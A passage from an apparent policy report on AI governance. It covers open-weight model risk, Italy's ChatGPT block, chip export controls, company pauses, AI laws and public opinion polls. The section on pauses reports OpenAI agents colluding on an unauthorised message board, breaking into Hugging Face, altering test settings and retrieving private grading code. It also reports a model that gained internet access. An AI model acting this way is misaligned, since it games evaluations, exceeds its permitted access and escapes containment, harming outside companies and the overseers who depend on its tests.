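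Filtering also doesn't stop a model from answering questions when it is given the relevant text, which an agent could find by searching the web. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. All the models were small, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. These results support requiring developers to filter their training data, but they don't yet justify letting developers release any model trained on filtered data.

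### Testing the worst case

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous other people could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had good engineers and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they removed the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser and another on hacking puzzles.

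The biology version improved substantially and did slightly better than other open models on some tests, but on most tests it still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged would not meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. The hacking version hardly improved, and without hints it completed none of the simulated network attacks. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model was below the company's threshold for high risk in both areas.

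Testing a retrained version of gpt-oss gives much better evidence than testing the model as released, because attackers can retrain it. But the researchers used fairly simple tools and limited data, so a determined attacker might do better, and the weights will still be available when better methods appear. The researchers also did not retrain the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

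OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without the cut. This result helps to interpret *Deep Ignorance*, because reducing dangerous material may achieve little unless developers remove nearly all of it.

### From marginal risk to staged release

OpenAI's comparison with other open models follows a method that Kapoor and colleagues set out in 2024 for assessing how much risk an open model adds beyond that posed by closed models, search engines and other tools people already have. An analyst first identifies a threat and the existing risk and defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties.

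Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In a preliminary analysis, they found little added risk from using open models to find software flaws, partly because defenders could use the models too. But they found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce, so the method does not always favour openness. The finding about software flaws is out of date because it concerned models far weaker than GLM-5.3.

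This comparison can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If ten releases in a row each raised a danger score by 3 points above the best earlier open model, each might seem acceptable, but together they would raise it by 30. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. Kapoor and colleagues said that their method is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits.

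Later proposals put more of the burden on the developer. Tse and colleagues would set lower warning levels for open models, because closed ones have monitoring and access controls that can stop some misuse. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could still be open to everyone. For a riskier model with clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download the weights, and others might use it in a controlled environment without receiving them. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access.

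Limiting downloads to vetted researchers does not reliably prevent leaks. If 1,000 researchers received the weights and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights soon spread. Giving researchers access in a controlled environment is safer because the developer can withdraw it, but they can then run only the experiments that the environment permits.

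### Who benefits from open weights

Research is the best-documented benefit of releasing model weights. Scientists need the weights to study a model's internal workings in detail or test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. But weights alone do not let outsiders reproduce a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires.

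Open models are also cheap. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both small companies and attackers benefit from the lower cost.

Some evidence suggests that open models increase competition. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. That figure leaves out everyone who goes directly to a company such as OpenAI. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because they were harder to deploy. Kapoor and colleagues say open weights are unlikely to make the chip industry less concentrated.

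Governments value open models mainly for independence, because a foreign developer cannot switch off a model that a government has downloaded. Switzerland has gone further and trained a national model on public supercomputers. Most countries still depend on others for new versions, and seven of the eight open models on Mozilla's list were Chinese. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open models contribute to the economy, so nobody can yet reliably compare their total economic benefit with the risks.

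### Evidence and judgements about power

Better measurements could resolve much of this dispute. The unresolved questions in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) include how well safeguards work and how much risk open models add beyond that from closed ones. Researchers could repeat the filtering experiment on a much larger model. They could also give novices harmless laboratory tasks, some with an open model and some with only a search engine, and compare the results.

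Measurement can also show how well open models limit the power of leading companies. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can. If AI research became automated and the length doubled every month, the same lag would let the best closed model handle tasks 21 times as long. So even if open models limit the power of leading companies today, they might not if progress became very fast.

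But experiments can't settle who should choose the trusted users. A vetting system gives that power to a government or a company, which could exclude critics and rivals as well as criminals. People who distrust their government may reasonably accept more risk of misuse to keep a model that nobody can take away. Others may think it unfair that strangers can publish a dangerous model and expose them to a risk of attack they never agreed to.

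## AI controls and pauses in practice

Governments and companies have already tried several small-scale limits on AI, including a national block on one product, controls on chip sales and short pauses in training. None was a lasting ban on developing frontier models, but they are direct evidence of how people and companies respond to such limits.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. The authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data and its lack of age checks, not to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to their data being used for training.

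Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Italy's sudden block of ChatGPT to measure how much programmers depended on it. They collected hourly data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, on more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. They counted releases, which are packaged versions of software, because a programmer has to write and debug code before publishing one. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, so if releases had fallen from 10 an hour to 4 in Italy and from 10 to 9 in the other countries, they would have attributed a fall of 5 an hour to the block.

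On working days before the block, the two groups had very similar output throughout the day, which makes the comparison more convincing. Italian output fell by about 50 per cent on the first two working days after the block, then recovered. At the same time, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's address.

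The recovery has at least two possible explanations: programmers got around the block, or they went back to working as they had before ChatGPT. In a follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. They had daily figures for searches but not for VPN use, and they note that many employers forbid such tools on work computers. They also warn that their results cover only the very short run.

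*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a much smaller fall in productivity, of 8.7 per cent. It points out that evasion makes a ban's measured effect too small, because some people counted as blocked still had access. If a quarter of Italian users had evaded the block, for example, the fall for those without access would have been about 11.6 per cent. The large difference between the two studies is a reason not to rely on either figure.

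Italy banned the use of ChatGPT within its borders, but OpenAI could continue to train models elsewhere. People could easily evade the ban with a VPN, which is a warning mainly about limits on release, since a VPN cannot hide a data centre with 10,000 chips from inspectors. The ban also suggests that a temporary block can get results when the regulator's conditions are clear and the company wants to return to the market. OpenAI could meet Italy's conditions in weeks, whereas nobody yet knows how to meet a condition such as proving that superintelligence is safe.

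### Export controls on chips

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The stated aim was to limit China's military use of advanced computing. Because American companies could still train models of any size, the controls provide evidence about how well a government can keep chips from a rival, but not about whether slower development makes AI safer.

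US limits on chip exports to China have changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that complied with the 2022 rules, and the government tightened the rules a year later to cover them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. These changes make it hard to attribute what happened in China to any single policy.

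Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting the company's AI chips. But on 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing them. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that such chips had reached China illegally. The admission is credible because it was against his company's interest, but it does not narrow the wide range in the MIRI drafters' estimate of how many chips smugglers have brought in.

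Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. Senators from both parties questioned him about its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies use chips abroad over the internet (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A rule that covers only shipments would not cover this, because the customer never has to bring a chip into China. The inquiry is continuing, and the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

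Critics of the controls point to the success of Chinese models, the best of which was only about three months behind the American frontier in early December. The controls did not stop China from building very capable AI, but without them Chinese companies might have been level or ahead. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

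Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If compute doubles every six months, the Chinese company will reach the American company's present level in about 11 months. Its models would therefore be roughly 11 months behind if compute alone determined capability. The measured gap is smaller, possibly because of distillation, stolen or published research, better algorithms, or unreleased American models. Researchers would need to separate these causes before they could say how much time the controls had gained.

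Export controls are also harder to enforce than an agreement that included China would be. American officials have to stop chips from reaching a country whose government wants them, whereas under MIRI's draft agreement both governments would help to register chips and inspect each other's sites. However, a hidden chip market that developed under the controls would make such an agreement harder to start.

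### From an open letter to real pauses

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading company announced a pause and no government imposed one. In May, Google said it was training its next large model, Gemini.

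Nobody outside the companies could have checked whether they were complying. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so OpenAI may have temporarily done part of what the letter requested without agreeing to it. It could still buy chips and prepare its next training run.

After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities, the companies had a more concrete reason to stop. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code.

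OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In late August, it reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper says that this and similar breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs. The sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill cited the incident, as did Dario Amodei when he first called for pacing. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

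On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Exactly two weeks later, it said it would soon release its Astra model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged Astra to have reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so it would at first give only trusted testers the strongest hacking capabilities. The August pause therefore did little to hold back the company's products. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reason both to appear careful and to keep growing.

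In a second, more extensive pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test this containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

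These measures show that a pause can be useful when engineers know which fault to fix. Eleven days gave them enough time to work on a leak in a container, but that does not establish how much researchers would learn about alignment in a pause of several years. OpenAI also chose the conditions for restarting, and outsiders had to rely largely on its own account of whether it had met them. OpenAI acted alone, so its pauses are no evidence that rivals would follow. Anthropic later delayed one training run by six weeks, but this was a separate decision, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

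### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act contains both bans and restrictions. Since February 2025, it has prohibited certain uses of AI. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

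The EU AI Act does not prohibit any level of capability. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. MIRI's proposed agreement would make training illegal at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the act's threshold.

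European legislators found it easier to write bans on uses that they could describe exactly and that few companies needed. An inspector can find out whether an employer has bought software that reads faces, and the employer can manage without it. Legislators imposed duties on developers of valuable general-purpose models rather than banning the models, although the European Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn if necessary. The EU AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is weaker on models used only inside the company that developed them, where an intelligence explosion might begin.

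Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers, but none of the laws requires a company to get approval before training or releasing a model.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
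| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The Illinois law is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits matter because they check whether a company follows the framework it has published. The first ones are more than a year away.

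Reporting deadlines are also less strict than they look, because they run from when a company finds out about an incident. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. With a similar delay, a regulator might hear of an incident about four weeks after it began under California's deadline, or about two and a half weeks after under New York's. California's law may not require a report of such an incident at all. Its definition of an incident includes loss of control of a model only if this causes death or injury. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developers, but whether it would apply is arguable. Legislators could fix this by requiring reports of any serious unauthorised access to outside computers.

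The fines are small for the companies covered. New York caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and its law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company that expected to gain more than the fine by ignoring the rule would have to be deterred mainly by bad publicity, lawsuits or the threat of stricter laws.

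### Federal oversight without a licensing law

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, during OpenAI's second pause, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, they agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically, as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on the same day Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies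 instead of regulating them.

President Trump also signed an executive order that day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The administration's new term, "super intelligence", covers far more than the systems that researchers call superintelligence. This could cause confusion if Congress ever debates a ban, since officials would be using almost the same word for existing products and a possible future danger.

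On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead it, and Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The accord's external audits will be of little use unless someone sets standards for the auditors and protects their independence, and the Force is an obvious body to do so.

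The government seems to be stricter in practice than in its public position. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of the approach. He does not name the models or explain why officials objected to them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decisions were sensible.

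If the report is right, frontier developers already face something close to licensing, although Congress has not required it. The NSA can use classified knowledge and act faster than a new regulator could. But a company that does not know the standard cannot design a model to meet it, and the public cannot tell whether officials are favouring certain companies.

### A request to pause cryptography research

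The NSA's involvement became public because of a dispute about encryption, the mathematical methods that keep data such as bank transactions private. VandeHei says that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer of 2026 that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did.

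According to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA asked the two companies to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA has since disputed that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so the exact request remains uncertain.

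On 2 December, the NSA publicly called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Eight large technology companies supported the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the warnings confused even cybersecurity experts and that the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

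The two companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The weaknesses do not affect the official American post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

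Anthropic has not kept all such research secret. Earlier in 2026, it published an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company is therefore restricting publication according to likely harm, releasing results that mainly help other researchers and withholding those that could help attackers.

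The case for a pause rests largely on the risk of theft. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. Once the companies had found enough to justify replacing the old encryption methods, a more practical attack on those methods would help defenders little but could be very valuable to a thief. Access controls reduce the risk of theft but do not eliminate it.

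The companies answer that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies' own experience supports her argument, because researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. A third developer could probably do the same once its models were good enough at mathematics, even if it never set out to study encryption. A ban on one subject might therefore not stay effective for long while general capabilities continued to improve.

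If developers elsewhere are three to seven months behind, they might make similar discoveries by the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI might finish upgrading by then, but many banks, hospitals and government offices will probably take longer, and neither a pause nor secrecy can fully protect them. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, so an upgrade will not protect information they have already copied.

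A pause on all cryptography research would also stop researchers from testing the new methods before the whole world relies on them. A narrower rule would be better. Companies could stop developing practical attacks on the old systems, keep the existing findings under strict control and continue to look for faults in the new methods. The NSA could check compliance with this rule more easily than a general promise of caution if the companies gave it records of the cryptography computing jobs their models ran.

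## What the public and experts say they want

Regulators, intelligence officials and AI companies have set the limits on AI so far. Polls show that most Americans would support stricter limits, but how strict they want them to be depends heavily on how the pollster asks.

### From regulation to a permanent ban

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, paid for the most detailed poll on superintelligence. The institute also published the 2023 pause letter and organised the Statement on Superintelligence. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the poll between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", the poll's term for superintelligence, which mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks.

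The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe and controllable, or opposed it altogether. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this figure down. It reports that 30 per cent said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 per cent said it should be developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. (The institute also gives money to Transformer's publisher.) Fewer than a third therefore chose a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. A moratorium with a safety condition could attract both groups, if those who prefer a permanent ban accepted it as second best. Only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible.

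The pollster also asked respondents to rate several general approaches to advanced AI, one at a time. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had the support of 73 per cent, and an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe had 64 per cent. At least 37 per cent must have supported both, although a company cannot pause and continue slowly at the same time. The figures show how many people find each approach acceptable, but they don't show which one people would choose if they had to pick. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52 per cent supported unrestricted development.

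Other pollsters asked about a single option. Verasight, a commercial polling company, published *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a later survey by Bryson Gillette. Three more polls come from research centres with no campaign to promote. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) ran the other two.

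| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July to August 2025, 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% against |
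| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, about a quarter about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026, adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | 74% no, 13% yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June to July 2026, 1,320 people | Amount of AI regulation | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |

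The two pause questions got nearly the same result, although one pause could last much longer than the other. The pause in Verasight's question would end if Congress passed stronger regulations, which could happen within a year. The pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll would last until someone proved that advanced AI was safe, which might take decades. Respondents may not have thought much about how long either pause would last.

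The regulation questions are even less useful for judging how strict people want the rules to be, because someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants to close the data centres can both answer that the government is doing too little. Bryson Gillette's 2026 question was only about companies building superintelligence, so some of the 58 per cent who oppose that might accept a supervised public project.

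CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It reports that in September 2026 Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is consistent with a year earlier, when a minority supported a permanent ban.

Opinion has become somewhat more critical. The share of people who told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in 2026. The share who told Annenberg that there was too little regulation rose from 65 to 68 per cent between early 2026 and the summer. Among Republicans it rose from 53 to 58 per cent, but this could be chance, since Annenberg interviewed only about 500 Republicans each time. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

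### How the question changes the answer

The share of people who seem to fear extinction can more than double with a change of wording. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents to a Politico poll saw a "real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. About three months earlier, 27 per cent of the 3,008 registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument said extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent could call extinction both a real possibility and unlikely. The attack on Hugging Face took place between the two polls, so some people may also have become more worried.

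Some survey questions suggest the danger to the respondent. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether people could use AI in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or blackmail users. Of 2,000 adults, 63 per cent said yes. The examples probably raised that figure, but measuring by how much would require a second group to answer the same question without them.

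A 2023 comparison comes closer to such a test. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72 per cent of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. When the question was more detailed, 72 per cent still preferred to slow down, but 15 per cent preferred to speed up. The extra detail seems to have mainly affected people with no firm view.

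A poll question can also mention what people would give up. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of people in the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to take their time and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23 per cent preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. This is better evidence than a question that mentions no downside, but "breakthroughs" is vague and few people would choose mistakes. Support might be lower if the question described a particular cancer treatment arriving five years late.

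Polls that mention China get very different results depending on whether the question says that slowing down could mean falling behind. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents could choose the careful option while believing that the United States would still stay ahead. The Politico poll instead asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and its respondents were split. Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead.

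When people rate goals separately, they seem to care more about keeping AI under human control than about winning the race. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 43 per cent gave American leadership in AI that much importance. These polls therefore give little support to the claim that voters mainly want to win the race. But people can rate both goals highly without having decided which they would give up.

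Polls disagree on how many people think AI is moving too fast. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September, AP-NORC found 64 per cent, but Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported only half of voters. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap within one month, so the polls probably differed in their samples, questions or answer options. Compared with the 49 per cent that the AIMS survey found in 2023, the AP-NORC figure would suggest a large change in opinion and the poll Gold describes almost none.

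### Opinion outside the United States

Concern about AI is common outside the United States, but most international polls don't cover bans. Briefly's *International Polling Shows Fear of AI Across the World* describes a Pew survey of 25 countries, in which adults in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A person can be concerned about jobs or privacy without wanting to stop superintelligence, so the survey shows only that worry about AI is not limited to Americans.

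In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of those polled, 60 per cent would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent would require developers to prove their systems safe before release. As in the United States, a requirement to prove safety was more popular than a ban.

People also disagree about which country is winning the AI race that a slowdown might affect. *People around the world see a winner on AI* reports on a survey by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over half of Americans considered the United States the dominant AI power, and so did majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam. In the other 11 countries, including Britain, France and Canada, people saw China as the leader. Yet in Pew's survey of Americans, three times as many people said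 China was more advanced in developing AI as said the United States was, though many were unsure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might conclude that slowing down is too risky for America, or that America has no lead to lose by doing so.

### What researchers and other experts think

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the largest surveys of AI researchers. In the late 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences took part, about 15 per cent of those contacted. The median researcher put the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 per cent. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent. The second answer should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster.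 Different researchers answered the two questions, but the result suggests that describing a particular danger makes it seem more likely, even to specialists.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. Most researchers therefore did not favour a slowdown, despite a substantial fear of extinction. But they gave these answers three years ago, before AI agents had broken into outside companies or taken over much of the work of AI research.

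A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the next five years. The five they expected to be most severe were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the results.

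The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to have a catastrophic outcome, with and without what the study calls pragmatic mitigations. For competitive dynamics, their estimate was 16.6 per cent without mitigations and 10 per cent or less with them, while for power centralisation it stayed above 10 per cent even with mitigations. If the experts are right, these mitigations can do more about a race between developers than about the concentration of power. That counts somewhat against a single project, which would concentrate power further in order to end the race. But the experts did not rate a single project or any particular ban, so this is an inference from their answers.

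This study also used "catastrophic" for very different events, including those that caused more than a million deaths and those that caused financial losses above $100 billion. A severe cyberattack could cause such losses without threatening humanity's survival, so the percentages are much higher than estimates of extinction. The same paper cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent.

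### Why a letter is not a sample

Employees of frontier companies gave their own view in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta signed it, including senior executives. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories and names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as one of them.

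Lifland and colleagues quote the letter as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so someone who wants to stop today and someone who thinks a slowdown may never be necessary could both sign. OpenAI took a similar position. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it accepted that the world may need to pace AI at some point.

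A letter lists only the people who agree with it. If 15,000 employees could have signed, 1,324 signatures would be about 9 per cent of them. The rest might have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the letter. Pollsters avoid this problem by choosing people before learning their opinions and recording those who disagree. The letter is still valuable evidence because many of its signatories know more than the public about how fast unreleased models are improving. It shows that support for preparing to slow down extends into the companies' leadership, but not that most employees share it.

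Polls of the general public are a poor guide to what people who build AI want, because they include few of them. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 adults, 52 per cent of those who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but if there were 60 such people, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. A confidential survey of randomly chosen employees at each frontier company would be much better, particularly if it had separate questions about a research compute cap, a waiting period and a full pause.

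### Political room and consent

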